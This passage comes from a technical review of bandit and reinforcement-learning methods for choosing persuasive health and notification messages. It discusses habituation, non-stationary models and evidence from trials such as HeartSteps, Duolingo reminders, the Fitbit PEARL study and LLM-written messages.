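This gap probably overstates the benefit, because the policy and the simulated responses both came from the same data. With an average of 59 responses per state-action pair and a reward standard deviation of roughly 0.5 within each pair, each estimated mean has a standard error of about 0.07. Even if all five strategies worked equally well, the one that looked best in each state would appear about 0.08 better than average by chance.

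The best policy also depends on which data the coach learns from. In the 2022 paper, Albers and colleagues repeatedly drew 2,000 of the 2,366 samples and recalculated the policy. The resulting Q-value policies agreed only moderately, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.54, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

Albers and colleagues note that all their approaches assume stationarity. They expect that repetition could weaken a strategy or, for planning, strengthen it, and they name ROGUE as one way to model this. The assumption matters especially for the simulation, which extends to 100 attempts, although no participant had more than five sessions.

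### Training on first impressions

In the 2022 trial, all four levels learned from the same 516 samples, one per person. Each sample linked the strategy from session 1 to the effort the person reported in session 2. The training data therefore described only how people responded to the coach's first attempt to persuade them.

Albers and colleagues suggest that a novelty effect could explain why the more complex levels seemed to do worse for people who were less involved in the activities. Everyone may have started with high expectations, which some users lost as they discovered the coach's limits. The algorithms would then have learned from these users' early enthusiasm and applied the results after it had faded. The more complex levels fit the early data more closely, so this change would have affected them most. The explanation is plausible, but the evidence for a negative effect in this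 group is weak, since there was still a 26% probability that complexity helped their effort between sessions 3 and 4.

Albers and colleagues propose giving less weight to samples from the start of a person's time with the system. The forgetting factor in discounted UCB instead weights samples by calendar date. A new user's first response is an early sample even if it arrived yesterday, while a response from last month may come from someone who already knew the coach well. A long-running coach may need both kinds of weight. Albers and colleagues add that the weights for later samples also need care, since people's preferences can keep changing.

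Weighting reduces the effective amount of data. If the four measured sessions supplied equal numbers of samples, and each session counted twice as much as the one before, 2,366 samples would be equivalent to about 1,570 equally weighted ones. The later samples also come only from people who stayed, so giving them more weight makes the results less representative of people who might leave.

### Choosing activities as well as messages

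In the 2022 trial, the activity mattered more than how the coach promoted it. In session 3, under the best-performing level, people highly involved in the activities reported 2.84 points more effort than the others, while the four levels differed by at most 0.29 points. Albers, Neerincx and Brinkman (2025), in *Reinforcement learning for proposing smoking cessation activities that build competencies*, therefore developed a coach that chooses which activity to propose.

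The 1,710 samples came from 542 smokers, who received random activities in up to five sessions. Of the 53 activities, 44 were meant to build competencies that experts consider useful for quitting, such as practical skills or insight into one's strengths. The other nine were meant to persuade people that certain competencies were worth having. The model's state included the user's energy, two beliefs about what helps people quit, and current levels of six competencies.

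In simulations, five activities chosen by the full MDP built 91% of the competencies that the program could teach, compared with 54% for random activities. Planning ahead contributed very little. A version that ignored future beliefs and energy reached 90%, and one that ignored all future states, which makes it a contextual bandit, reached 89%. Without current beliefs and energy, the figure fell to 76%.

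The persuasive activities changed beliefs by 0.17 to 1.39 points on a scale from −10 to 10. But no optimal policy included any of them, because activities that built competencies directly achieved more. This result might differ in a longer program, where a change in belief would have more time to produce benefits, or in a model that distinguished more levels of belief than just above and below average.

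Although this model has 32,768 states, the data only had to cover eight combinations of energy and beliefs. Each of these is paired with 4,096 combinations of competency levels, which change by a rule that the designers fixed in advance. Each activity adds to a competency in proportion to the user's effort and to how much experts judged the activity to contribute. The model can therefore keep a detailed record of past activities without learning how that record changes.

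### Putting exposure history into the state

A designer can treat exposure in the same way, because the coach's past messages are always known. In the two-message example, the state could be the number of rounds since the coach last used A, recorded as zero, one, or two or more. Each message then has a fixed success rate in each state, and the current state and chosen message determine the next state. The MDP is therefore stationary, even though A's effect still changes with repetition.

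Ordinary planning now finds the best schedule. With any discount factor above about 0.26, the optimal policy sends A only after two rounds of rest, which produces the cycle A, B, B. With a lower discount factor, the extra reward from waiting is discounted too heavily, so the coach alternates the two messages, as the greedy policy does. The smoking coach's discount factor of 0.85 would be high enough to make waiting optimal.

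The difficulty is the number of combinations. Suppose the smoking coach records three exposure levels (unused, used once, and used at least twice) for each of its four active strategies. That gives $3^4=81$ exposure histories. With eight psychological states and five choices, the number of state-action pairs rises from 40 to

$$81\times 8\times 5=3{,}240$$

The 2,366 transitions would provide less than one sample per pair on average. Each person supplied at most four transitions, so no sample had more than three earlier exposures behind it. Only 31 of the 81 histories need three exposures or fewer. The other 50 could not occur in the trial, so many pairs would have no samples however many people took part. Observing those histories would require each person to participate for longer.

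Recording only the last strategy requires less data. It multiplies the 40 pairs by five, giving 200 pairs with about 12 samples each. This state can show whether a commitment appeal works less well directly after another one, but it cannot distinguish a second consecutive appeal from a tenth or show whether a strategy needs more than one session of rest.

| State includes | State-action pairs | Average samples per pair |
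|---|---|---|
| Psychological state only | 40 | 59 |
| Last strategy as well | 200 | 12 |
| Three exposure levels per strategy as well | 3,240 | 0.7 |

Even 59 samples per pair are too few to reliably detect effects of this size. To detect a difference of 0.1 in reward between two strategies in the same state, with a 5% false-positive rate and 80% power, a trial would need about 390 responses to each strategy. Covering all 40 pairs would take about 15,700 samples, and 200 pairs about 78,000.

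A designer can reduce these numbers by assuming that exposure has the same effect in every psychological state. The expected reward is then one of 40 base values plus an adjustment for the chosen strategy's exposure level. With two adjustments for each of four strategies, the reward model has 48 coefficients instead of 3,240. The assumption could be wrong, for example if confident users tolerate more repetition than others, but a designer can test it by adding a few interaction terms.

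Exposure may also affect transitions between psychological states. A third appeal to experts might fail and also make a user less willing to do the next activity. The same additive approach could work for these probabilities. Albers and colleagues similarly suggest adding information on habits to the state for later stages of quitting, since an established habit takes less effort and awareness to maintain.

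### Letting the model itself drift

Exposure history cannot account for changes caused by outside events. A smoker may respond differently after losing a job, even if the coach's messages and the smoker's answers to its questions are the same as before. *Reinforcement Learning for Non-Stationary Markov Decision Processes* (Cheung, Simchi-Levi and Zhu, 2020) allows both the rewards and the transition probabilities to change over time.

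They limit these changes with two variation budgets. The budget for rewards, $B_r$, works as it does for bandits. The budget for transitions is

$$B_p=\sum_{t=1}^{T-1}\max_{s,a}\sum_{s'}\left|p_{t+1}(s'\mid s,a)-p_t(s'\mid s,a)\right|$$

where $p_t(s'\mid s,a)$ is the transition probability in round $t$. If the chance that a plan motivates an unmotivated user falls from 0.5 to 0.3, the chance that the user stays unmotivated rises by the same amount, so this change uses 0.4 of the budget.

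The algorithm estimates rewards and transition probabilities from the last $W$ rounds. It forms a confidence set around each estimate, which contains all values compatible with the recent data. It searches these sets for the most favorable model and follows the best policy for that model. It recalculates the policy at least every $W$ rounds, and sooner if some state-action pair has been used as many times since the last update as in the window before that update.

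A sliding window with an ordinary confidence bonus is enough for bandits, but Cheung and colleagues found that it can fail for MDPs, because an average of several easy environments can look like a very hard one. For example, suppose a user is either motivated or unmotivated, and the coach has two messages. On any day, one message is certain to change the user's state and the other is certain to leave it unchanged. The messages swap roles every ten days.

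The coach could change the user's state on any day by choosing the right message. But suppose that on 38 of 40 days it happens to send the message that has no effect that day. In one of the two states, it records one change in 11 uses of the first message and none in nine uses of the second. By these estimates, leaving this state takes 11 days on average, although the right message would always do it in one. The error grows with a longer window and longer periods between swaps, and ordinary confidence sets reduce it but don't remove it.

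The travel time between states matters because a planner is unlikely to aim for a better state that it estimates to be almost unreachable. Cheung and colleagues measure this time by the diameter $D$, the expected travel time between the two hardest-to-connect states under the best policy for that trip. Their regret bound is proportional to $D$.

They solve the problem by making every confidence set for transition probabilities wider by an amount $\eta$. The condition for a set of probabilities $p$ to be in the set becomes

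$$\sum_{s'}\left|p(s'\mid s,a)-\hat p(s'\mid s,a)\right|\le 2\sqrt{\frac{2S\ln(SAT/\delta)}{N(s,a)}}+\eta$$

where $\hat p$ is the estimate, $S$ the number of states, $A$ the number of choices, $N(s,a)$ the number of recent uses of the pair and $\delta$ the accepted chance of error. With $\eta=0.2$, the planner can assume that any move is 0.1 more likely than the ordinary set allows. It can then count on reaching the other state within ten days on average, even if the recent data show no such move.

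In the proof, there are two possibilities whenever the algorithm updates its policy. Either the true current model lies in the widened set, so the planner has a model with a small diameter available, or the probabilities have moved by at least $\eta$ within the window. The budget allows the second case at most about $B_p/\eta$ times, and each occurrence can spoil about $W$ rounds. The widening itself costs up to about $\eta$ per round, and learning from a limited window costs about $1/\sqrt W$ per round. Leaving out constants, the diameter and the numbers of states and choices, and writing $B$ for the total budget, the regret is at most about

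$$\frac{BW}{\eta}+\eta T+\frac{T}{\sqrt W}$$

The first two terms balance at $\eta=\sqrt{BW/T}$. The best window is then $\sqrt{T/B}$, which gives regret of order $B^{1/4}T^{3/4}$. Halving the regret per round requires cutting the variation per round to one-sixteenth of its original value, compared with one-eighth for bandits.

If the budgets are unknown, a second algorithm can choose the window and the widening. It divides the run into blocks, tries a different pair of settings in each, and favors the pairs that earn more reward. The state at the start of a block depends on earlier choices, so this second algorithm has to be a version of EXP3 that handles an environment that reacts to its choices. The regret rate stays the same. MASTER's claimed regret rate for MDPs is better and doesn't require knowing the budgets, but the doubts about its proof and thresholds apply here too.

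For a single user, these guarantees are again too weak to be useful. With the smoking coach's eight states and five choices, a year of daily messages and a total budget of 2, the recommended window is about 296 days, or about seven responses for each of the 40 state-action pairs. With $\delta=0.05$, the confidence set for a pair excludes nothing until the pair has about 200 responses, even without widening. Reaching that number for every pair would take about 8,000 messages. A coach with 1,000 daily users could collect them in eight days if it assumed that one model fits everyone and that users visit all the states evenly.

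A model based on features needs less data because it doesn't estimate each state-action pair separately. Wang and colleagues extended their weighted estimates to MDPs in which a limited number of coefficients determines all transition probabilities. In one version the probabilities are linear in the coefficients, and in the other they follow a multinomial logit function, which ensures that they are nonnegative and sum to 1. Regret is of order $\Delta^{1/4}T^{3/4}$ in both cases, where $\Delta$ is the total movement of the coefficients. This was the first dynamic regret bound for the logit version. A coach could use exposure counts as features and let their coefficients drift with the season.

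For this to work, the state or the features have to include exposure, because Cheung and colleagues' guarantee doesn't cover drift that the coach causes. Neither do the guarantees for bandits that discard or down-weight old data.

Including exposure also makes the benchmark more useful. Cheung and colleagues' version of dynamic regret uses the best long-run average reward that a planner could achieve if the current model stayed fixed, rather than the best immediate reward. If the two-message coach records how long it has gone without sending A, this average is 0.467, so alternating A and B incurs regret.

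### Choosing whom to contact

Some health programs can call only a few participants each week, so they have to choose whom to call. A restless bandit model of such a program treats each participant as an arm with a state, such as engaged or disengaged. A call changes the probabilities of moving between states, but participants also change state without one. The program earns a reward for every engaged participant, including those it didn't call.

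Finding the best policy is intractable for large groups, even when all the probabilities are known. With 100 people and two states each, there are $2^{100}$ possible combinations of states. Whittle avoided this problem by replacing the limit on calls with a penalty for each call. Each person then becomes a separate small MDP, in which the program decides whether a call is worth the penalty. *Online Learning of Whittle Indices for Restless Bandits with Non-Stationary Transition Kernels* (Shisher, Tripathi and colleagues, 2025) defines the Whittle index of a person's state as the lowest penalty at which calling and not calling are equally good. If the program can make 20 calls, it calls the 20 people with the highest indices.

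This ranking makes sense only if the problem is indexable, meaning that if the program shouldn't call in a given state, raising the penalty for calling never changes that. If this and some further conditions hold, the index policy comes close to the optimum as the number of people grows.

A simple example shows how the index differs from the immediate effect of a call. Suppose each week of engagement is worth 1 and calls make no difference to people who are already engaged. Let $p_0$ and $p_1$ be the chances that a disengaged person is engaged next week without and with a call, and let $q$ be the chance that an engaged person stays engaged. With discount factor $\gamma$, the index of a disengaged person is

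$$\frac{\gamma(p_1-p_0)}{1-\gamma(q-p_0)}$$

The numerator is the discounted effect of a call on next week's engagement, and the denominator accounts for how long the effect lasts. The table uses a discount factor of 0.95 and two hypothetical participants in a program for new mothers.

| Participant | Engaged next week without a call | With a call | Stays engaged | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asha | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.90 | 1.58 |
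| Meera | 0.10 | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.80 |

A call is more likely to bring Meera back next week, but Asha would stay engaged longer, so the program should call Asha. If seasonal work then lowers Asha's chance of staying engaged from 0.90 to 0.50, her index falls to 0.61 and Meera should get the call. A program that still uses last season's estimate would wrongly call Asha.

The same model can represent people who tire of being called. The designer could split each engagement state by the number of recent calls, so that a call has less effect on someone who has just had several. The index would then usually be lower right after a call and rise again as the person's tolerance recovers. With two engagement states and three exposure levels, each person has six states, but the program's record of its calls rules out most transitions between them. Shisher and colleagues' algorithm can use this information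 to simplify its calculations and reduce exploration.

Their algorithm estimates each arm's transition probabilities from a sliding window. It widens the confidence sets by the most that the probabilities could have drifted during the window, then calculates the indices from the most favorable probabilities in the sets. There are $T$ episodes, each with several decisions. The probabilities stay fixed within an episode and change by at most $V/T$ between episodes, where $V$ is the arm's variation budget. This rules out sudden changes, such as the loss of a job. Regret is of order $V^{1/3}T^{2/3}$. In simulations of wireless scheduling and a standard artificial problem, the algorithm had lower regret than a similar method for fixed probabilities.

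Hung, Hsieh and Wang (2025), in *Non-Stationary Restless Multi-Armed Bandits with Provable Guarantee*, allow the probabilities to change in every round and by uneven amounts. They give each arm its own window, shorter for arms that change faster, and widen the confidence sets as Cheung and colleagues do. For $N$ arms, regret is of order $N^2B^{1/4}T^{3/4}$. Treating the whole group as one MDP would give a bound that grows exponentially with the number of people. Both analyses measure regret in a relaxed problem, in which the limit on calls need not hold exactly every week. Hung and colleagues mention health care as a possible use but did not test their method on patients or health data.

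Separate windows are a problem if calls are rare. For two states, a year of weekly decisions and a budget of 0.5 per person, Hung and colleagues' formula gives a window of about 20 weeks, ignoring constants. If the program can call 5% of participants each week, the average person gets one call in that time. One response is almost no evidence of how calls affect that person, let alone of whether their effect is changing.

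*Context in Public Health for Underserved Communities* (2024) presents BCoR, a method designed with ARMMAN, an Indian nonprofit that runs a maternal-health program. BCoR combines Thompson sampling with a hierarchical Bayesian model, in which estimates for a person with few observations draw on data from others. It also uses information about participants and allows their behavior to change over time. Its designers aimed for good performance in this program rather than a better regret bound, and they report that stronger theoretical guarantees did not always lead to better results in practice.

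## Systems tested on real users

To measure how much modeling repetition helps, a trial has to compare two versions of the same learner that differ only in whether they use each person's exposure history. CyberAgent, a Japanese advertising company, ran such a test with display ads. Most other live tests compare a whole new system with an older one or with random choice, so any gain could also come from better ranking or personalization.

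### Fatigue in advertising

*Fatigue-Aware Ad Creative Selection* (Moriwaki, Fujita and colleagues, 2019) studies ads meant to bring lapsed players back to three mobile games. Each arm was an ad, the reward was a click, and each campaign had 5 to 21 ads. In a sample of company data, 65% of users saw the same ad more than once within 24 hours.

The algorithm gives every candidate ad $a$ a fatigue score for each user:

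$$\kappa(a)=\sum_j s(a,j)\,h_j$$

Here $h_j$ is the number of times the user saw ad $j$ in the past 24 hours, and $s(a,j)$ is the similarity of the two ads' text and images, from 0 to 1. If a user has seen an ad three times and a different ad with a similarity of 0.39 once, the first ad's score is 3.39. The click model includes the terms $b_1\kappa+b_2\kappa^2$ and learns both coefficients from all users' data. The squared term allows the response to rise before it falls. The similarity weights let the algorithm account for overlap between ads without learning a separate effect for every pair.

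The baseline used the same contextual Thompson sampling without the two fatigue terms, and a third group received random ads. The test ran for a week, with about 1.1 million ad views per group. The table shows the results relative to random choice. A conversion means the player logged back in to the game.

| Outcome | Random | Baseline | With fatigue terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clicks, all campaigns | 1.00 | 1.04 | 1.08 |
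| Conversions, with or without a click | 1.00 | 1.04 | 1.09 |
| Clicks, campaign A | 1.00 | 0.95 | 1.21 |
| Clicks, campaign B | 1.00 | 1.03 | 1.04 |
| Clicks, campaign C | 1.00 | 1.11 | 1.32 |

The fatigue terms roughly doubled the learner's advantage over random choice. The difference from the baseline was significant at the 1% level for conversions but only at the 10% level for clicks. The tests may overstate the significance of both results if they treated repeated views by one person as independent.

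Some of the gain may come from protection against bad estimates rather than from accounting for habituation. In campaign A, which had the least data, the baseline did worse than random choice, probably because its estimates were unstable. A fatigue term can limit the harm from such errors by soon making the learner switch away from a poor ad it picked by mistake.

In the random group, click rates fell steadily as fatigue rose, while conversions both rose and fell. Moriwaki and colleagues suggest that people click on new ads out of curiosity but return to a game only after several exposures have conveyed the message. A changing mix of users could contribute to the falling click rate, as in the email-reminder example, because players who return to the game presumably leave the target audience. The comparison between algorithms avoids this problem because the company divided users among them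 by user ID. But the algorithm deleted exposures after 24 hours, so the test provides no evidence about habituation over weeks.

### Duolingo's recency penalty

Duolingo, a language-learning app, sends its users daily reminders to practice. The arms are reminder templates, and the reward is whether the user completes a lesson. In the data Duolingo has released, the user has two hours to respond. The company used to pick templates at random. According to *Hi, It's Duo: The AI Behind the Meme*, Duolingo's engineers analyzed about 200 million reminders and confirmed that templates a user had never seen were especially effective, but that the novelty wore off.

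Kevin Yancey and Burr Settles published the resulting algorithm in *A Sleeping, Recovering Bandit Algorithm for Optimizing Recurring Notifications* (2020). An arm is "sleeping" when it is unavailable, as a reminder about a streak of daily practice is for a user who has no streak. Users with long streaks tend to practice whatever they receive, which would make templates written for them look better than they are. The algorithm therefore compares each template only with other reminders sent to users who could have received it:

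$$s_a=\frac{\mu_a^+-\mu_a^-}{\mu_a^-}$$

Here $\mu_a^+$ is the success rate when these users receive template $a$, and $\mu_a^-$ is their success rate when they receive another one. If the rates are 22% and 20%, the score is 0.10. The algorithm then subtracts a recency penalty:

$$\tilde s_a=s_a-c\,2^{-d_a/h}$$

In this formula, $d_a$ is the number of days since the user last received the template, $c$ sets the size of the penalty, and $h$ is its half-life. A template the user has never seen has no penalty. The curve has the same form as the one Duolingo uses to model how people forget words. The algorithm chooses templates at random, with higher probabilities for those with higher adjusted scores, so it continues to explore.

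Suppose one template has a score of 0.05 and another, which the user hasn't seen for months, has 0.04. With a penalty of 0.02 and a half-life of 15 days, the first template's adjusted score is 0.031 the day after use and rises to 0.04, equal to the second's, after 15 days. The algorithm pools data across users to estimate the scores, but the penalty depends on each user's history, which the app records exactly.

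The penalty has the same form for every template, even if some wear out faster than others. This would matter in the two-message example, where A wears out and B doesn't. A coach that used the messages' rested success rates as scores and always sent the one with the higher adjusted score would never send B twice in a row, because B would carry the larger penalty right after use. It would therefore miss the best cycle of A, B, B. The error should be much smaller with a large pool of templates that wear out at similar rates.

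Yancey and Settles report increases of 0.5% in daily active users and 2% in new-user retention over what they call a strong baseline. These figures measure the whole algorithm, including its better ranking of templates, so they don't show how much the penalty for recently used templates added. The evidence that reminders lose their novelty is more direct, because it comes from reminders that Duolingo chose at random. Data from reminders chosen by the algorithm would be harder to interpret, because the algorithm repeats the templates it predicts will work.

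### The delayed cost of a HeartSteps prompt

*Personalized HeartSteps* (Liao, Greenewald and colleagues, 2019) describes a learning algorithm later added to HeartSteps, the walking app whose suggestions lost much of their effect in its first trial. Five times a day, the algorithm chooses between two arms, sending an activity suggestion or sending nothing. The reward is the logarithm of the user's step count over the next 30 minutes.

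A dosage variable summarizes recent exposure:

$$X_{t+1}=0.95\,X_t+E_{t+1}$$

where $E_{t+1}$ is 1 if the user received any suggestion since the last decision point and 0 otherwise. An exposure loses half its weight in about 13.5 decision points, or just under three days. Dosage also includes the app's separate prompts to interrupt sitting, so it measures how tired a user may be of prompts in general.

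Dosage enters the algorithm twice. It is one of the features that predict the immediate effect of a suggestion, along with location, use of the app and how much the user's activity at that time of day varies. It also determines the delayed cost:

$$\eta(x)=\gamma\,[H(x,0)-H(x,1)]$$

$H(x,0)$ and $H(x,1)$ are the expected discounted future rewards after sending nothing and after sending a suggestion at dosage $x$, and $\gamma$ is the discount factor. Every night, the algorithm calculates them by solving a small MDP in which a suggestion affects the future only through dosage. It then averages the result with an estimate from the first trial. At each decision point, the probability of sending a suggestion is the probability that the immediate effect exceeds $\eta(x)$, clipped to between 0.1 and 0.8.

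Suppose a suggestion raises the reward by $0.30-0.02x$. A bandit that considers only the next reward would keep sending until dosage reaches 15, when the effect is zero. But an extra suggestion also weakens later ones. If the coach goes on to send at half of all later decision points and the discount factor is 0.9, this cost is

$$0.5\times0.02\times\frac{0.9}{1-0.9\times0.95}\approx0.062$$

Sending a suggestion is worthwhile only at dosages below about 12. A steady dosage of 12 corresponds to receiving prompts at 60% of decision points, and a steady dosage of 15 corresponds to 75%. Unlike ROGUE-UCB, this algorithm can withhold a suggestion that would help now so that later ones keep their effect.

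The algorithm must also handle outside drift, such as a user walking less in winter. It models the effect of a suggestion as $(A_t-\pi_t)f(S_t)^\top\beta$, where $A_t$ is 1 if the app sent a suggestion and 0 otherwise, $\pi_t$ is the probability of sending one, $f(S_t)$ contains the features, and $\beta$ contains their coefficients. If the probability is 0.6, the first factor is 0.4 after a suggestion and −0.6 otherwise, which averages to zero. A poor model of how much the user walks without suggestions therefore doesn't bias the estimated effect. This doesn't protect against drift in the effect itself.

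In simulations based on the first trial, the algorithm earned more reward than a Thompson sampling bandit for 29 of 37 participants. The average gain over 90 days was equivalent to about 7% more steps in each half hour. The bandit had the same dosage feature but no penalty for delayed effects and no protection against a poor model of baseline walking, so the simulations can't show how much each difference contributed. The simulated responses also came from a model with the same dosage variable.

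*Personalized HeartSteps* reports a pilot with eight people who had used the app for 18 to 75 days. Seven of them walked more after decision points than in their first week, when they wore a tracker but received no suggestions. The average increase was 125 steps per half hour. The pilot had no comparison group, and the app had other components, so the results don't show that the algorithm caused the increase.

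Individual users' records show that the algorithm sometimes adapted poorly. One user's estimated response began to fade around July 10, but the probability of sending a suggestion didn't start to fall until July 16. For another user, the estimated effect fell below zero, yet the algorithm kept sending suggestions with probabilities between 0.2 and 0.4. The algorithm weights all of a user's past responses equally, so it adjusts slowly to a decline that dosage doesn't explain. Liao and colleagues planned to revise it in response to both cases.

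In *Is now a good time?*, O'Brien, Wu and colleagues applied the same general idea at Twitter, where too many notifications may lead users to disable them. Their reinforcement-learning system chose when to send notifications and improved user retention in a production experiment. Again, this result is for the whole system.

### Few responses and borrowed data

A single user's responses are usually too noisy to show which messages work. Suppose a message adds 200 steps a day, and a user's daily steps vary with a standard deviation of 2,500. Detecting the effect with 80% power and a 5% false-positive rate would take about 2,450 days with the message and as many without it, or more than 13 years in total. Measuring habituation would require even more data, because the learner would also have to estimate how the effect changes.

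Noise can also look like personalization. An algorithm that starts with the same settings for everyone will soon treat users differently, even if they all respond alike, because their records differ by chance. *Did we personalize?* (2023) proposes a resampling check and applies it to a HeartSteps trial with 91 users. The basic idea is to rerun the algorithm on simulated users who don't differ in the relevant way and see how often equally striking patterns appear.

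Most systems respond by borrowing data from other people. A common compromise is partial pooling, which averages a user's own estimated effect with the average effect in the population. If the user has had $n$ days with the message and $n$ without it, the weight on the user's own estimate is

$$w=\frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2+2\sigma^2/n}$$

where $\tau$ is the standard deviation of the true effect across people and $\sigma$ that of the daily noise. With $\tau=200$, $\sigma=2{,}500$ and $n=30$, the weight is 9%. If the population average is 200 steps and the user's own data show no effect at all, the combined estimate is still 182. This is sensible for most people, whose apparent lack of response is mainly noise. For someone who really doesn't respond, it means months of useless messages.

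Liao and colleagues' algorithm learns separately for each person but starts from a prior based on the first HeartSteps trial. For features that were statistically significant in that trial, the prior mean is the estimated effect. For the others, the prior mean is zero and the prior standard deviation is cut in half. This makes the algorithm more stable, but a real effect can easily miss significance in a trial of 37 people. Its prior is then concentrated around zero, so the algorithm needs more data from each new user to detect it. The first trial also lasted six weeks and enrolled healthy, sedentary adults, while the later one was planned to last 90 days and enroll people with mild hypertension, so a prior about habituation may not carry over.

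Pooling ratings is also a problem because people use rating scales differently. When Hofer and colleagues tested messages tailored to personality, stable differences between people accounted for 54% to 81% of the variation in ratings. A learner that ignores these differences can overrate a message just because generous raters happened to receive it.

Zhao (2026) warns in *The Evidence Ladder for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* that missing responses may reflect disengagement and should not count as neutral outcomes. If the people who tire of the messages fastest drop out, a pooled model will underestimate habituation for new users.

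A questionnaire can also supply prior information. In *Adaptive Persuasive Systems* (2012), Maurits Kaptein and colleagues used one to measure how susceptible each person was to different persuasive strategies. For two weeks, 73 participants received text messages intended to reduce snacking. The messages either matched a participant's scores, went against them, or were random. Snacking fell most in the group with matched messages.

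In *Personalizing Persuasive Technologies* (2015), Kaptein and colleagues distinguish such explicit profiles from implicit ones, which a system builds from a person's responses to earlier messages. An explicit profile is available on the first day but doesn't change when a strategy loses its effect. The snacking experiment shows a benefit from matching strategies to people, not from modeling repetition. Matching probably repeated a smaller set of strategies more often than random choice did, so over two weeks its benefit seems to have outweighed any extra habituation. This might not hold over several months.

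### A pooled learner in the Fitbit app

The largest of these health trials tested the Fitbit coach. *A Personalized Exercise Assistant using Reinforcement Learning (PEARL)*, the preprint by Armento Lee, Hegde and colleagues (2025), gives detailed results. The researchers randomly assigned 13,463 users to receive no messages, random messages, messages based on an initial survey, or messages chosen by the learner. The main analysis covers the 7,711 who met the criteria and had enough step data over the 60 days.

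The learner predicts the reward of each of its 12 arms with decision trees fitted to data from its whole group. It picks the arm with the highest predicted reward with probability 0.7 or 0.8, depending on how much its models' predictions differ, and otherwise picks an arm at random. It accounts for repetition only through the record of the past week's messages. All three groups that received messages had wording from the same pool, so the trial doesn't test whether varied wording helps.

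| Comparison | Difference in daily steps, month 1 | Month 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Learner vs. no messages | +296 | +210 |
| Learner vs. random messages | +218 | +147 |
| Learner vs. survey-based messages | +238 | +135 |
| Random messages vs. no messages | +78 | +63 |

The learner did significantly better than all three alternatives in the first month. In the second month, it did significantly better only than no messages, and that was not a planned primary comparison. None of the primary results was significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Even with about 1,900 people per group, the standard errors were about 80 steps, so the trial could not reliably detect differences of 135 or 147 steps.

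The smaller gains in month 2 are only weak evidence of habituation. A separate model of daily steps estimated that the learner's advantage over no messages shrank by 0.6 steps each day, with a 95% interval from a loss of 3.4 to a gain of 2.2. Over 30 days, this range runs from a loss of about 100 steps to a gain of about 65, which is compatible with both the observed drop from 296 to 210 and no decline.

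The learner favored messages about the benefits of exercise and planning at first, then shifted toward messages about the user's ability to exercise. It may have been responding to habituation, or it may have taken time to learn which theme had worked best from the start. Comparing it with a second learner that had no record of past messages could have helped distinguish these explanations and shown how much the record adds. In the journal version, Lee and colleagues conclude that long-term retention remains a challenge.

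### Bandits paired with language models

Newly written messages should delay habituation if people tire mainly of familiar wording, but none of the trials below shows that they do.

*LLM-Based Intelligent Notification Composition* (2026) makes the strongest claim, that click rates for template notifications usually fall by 15–25% over 30 days, while those for messages written by language models fall much more slowly. As evidence, it reports that PushGen, a system for writing push notifications, had 18% higher engagement than templates after four weeks. But *PushGen* (2025) describes a live test of several days, in which click rates rose by 14% on the messages that the system replaced.

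Even if both figures are right and comparable, they imply little difference in habituation. Suppose templates lose 20% of their clicks over four weeks, while the lead of the new messages grows from 14% to 18%. The new messages would then lose about 17% of their clicks. Most of their lead would have existed from the start, because people liked them better on first reading.

Song, Hawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Tailored Behavior-Change Messaging for Physical Activity*, ran a 30-day study with 54 active participants. The arms were the same four types of message that Hofer, Song and colleagues used: self-monitoring, benefits of exercise, costs of inactivity, and social comparison. Participants rated the messages every day. The study compared five ways of choosing and writing them:

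| Who chooses the type | Who writes the message | Use of past messages |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | Fixed templates | None |
| Bandit | Fixed templates | Past ratings of each type |
| Language model | Language model | None |
| Language model | Language model | The last ten interactions, including the texts |
| Bandit | Language model | Past ratings of each type |

Messages written by the language model, GPT-4 Turbo, were rated substantially higher than the templates. Letting a bandit choose the message type worked about as well as letting the language model choose, and it avoided an uneven mix of types. Messages about benefits were rated higher than those about costs. Evidence on longer-term motivation was limited because only some participants completed the surveys at both the start and end of the study.

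The bandit itself neither modeled repetition nor adapted the type to the user's situation. It predicted the reward of arm $a$ as

$$X_t^\top\beta+\gamma_a$$

where $X_t$ describes the user's current state, $\beta$ contains the coefficients for that state, and $\gamma_a$ is the arm's own effect. The first term is the same for all four arms, so it cancels when the bandit compares them. A confident user and a discouraged one would therefore have the same chance of receiving each type. The language model supplied the personalization by adapting the text to the user's state and written comments.

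The higher ratings also don't show that fresh wording delayed habituation, since better messages would be rated higher from the first day. If fresh wording did delay it, the gap in ratings between templates and newly written messages would widen over the four weeks. The most direct test of whether a memory of past messages helps is to compare the two versions in which the language model makes both decisions, because only one of them had access to its earlier messages.

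Hayakawa, Yamamoto and colleagues (2026) ran a larger trial with 671 employees of an Asian technology company, reported in *Design of a Personalized Persuasive System Based on Estimated Psychological Traits*. They assigned each employee to one of three methods for choosing among six strategies, such as praising people who were ahead of their group or warning about the downsides of inactivity. The first method chose at random. The second chose at random from the three strategies that best fitted the person's estimated personality traits. The third used a reinforcement-learning algorithm, which based its choice on the person's recent completion of exercise plans, activity in the app and weekly trend. The algorithm's reward combined completed plans with the user's impressions and use of the app. Under all three methods, GPT-4o wrote a new message each time to reduce fatigue.

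After six weeks, the reinforcement-learning group completed exercise on about 50% of days with a plan, 10.4 percentage points more than the random group and 6.3 more than the trait-based group. The reported p-value of 0.00002 overstates the evidence for the difference from the random group. If each of the 262 people in the two groups counted once, this difference would give a chi-squared value of about 3, which isn't significant at the 5% level. The reported value is 17.8, so the test apparently treated each person's days as independent. The analysis also excluded the roughly 40% of participants who had reported fewer than two completed plans, although this share was similar in all groups.

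The algorithm's state and reward didn't include how often a user had seen each strategy, so it could respond to habituation only indirectly, after the person had become less active. Hayakawa and colleagues also note that they can't separate the effect of the written messages from the effect of the strategy choice, because the chosen strategy shaped the text.

Completion rates fell sharply from the start in all three groups, even though everyone received newly written messages. A fourth group with fixed templates would have shown whether the new wording at least slowed the decline.

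## Choosing a reward when persuasion has side effects

Clicks, steps and ratings measure what a message achieves soon after the coach sends it. But a message can also drive the user away, weaken later messages or change what the user wants. A learning algorithm accounts for these effects only if its reward reflects them or the designer restricts its choices.

### The cost of losing a user

Suppose a message raises today's reward by $g$ but also raises the chance that the user leaves for good by $\Delta p$. If $V$ is the total future reward the coach can expect from a user who stays, it should send the message only if

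$$g>\Delta p\,V$$

With a gain of 0.10, an added dropout risk of 0.01 and a future value of 15, the expected loss from dropout is 0.15, so sending the message has a net value of −0.05. A coach that ignores dropout would send it every day.

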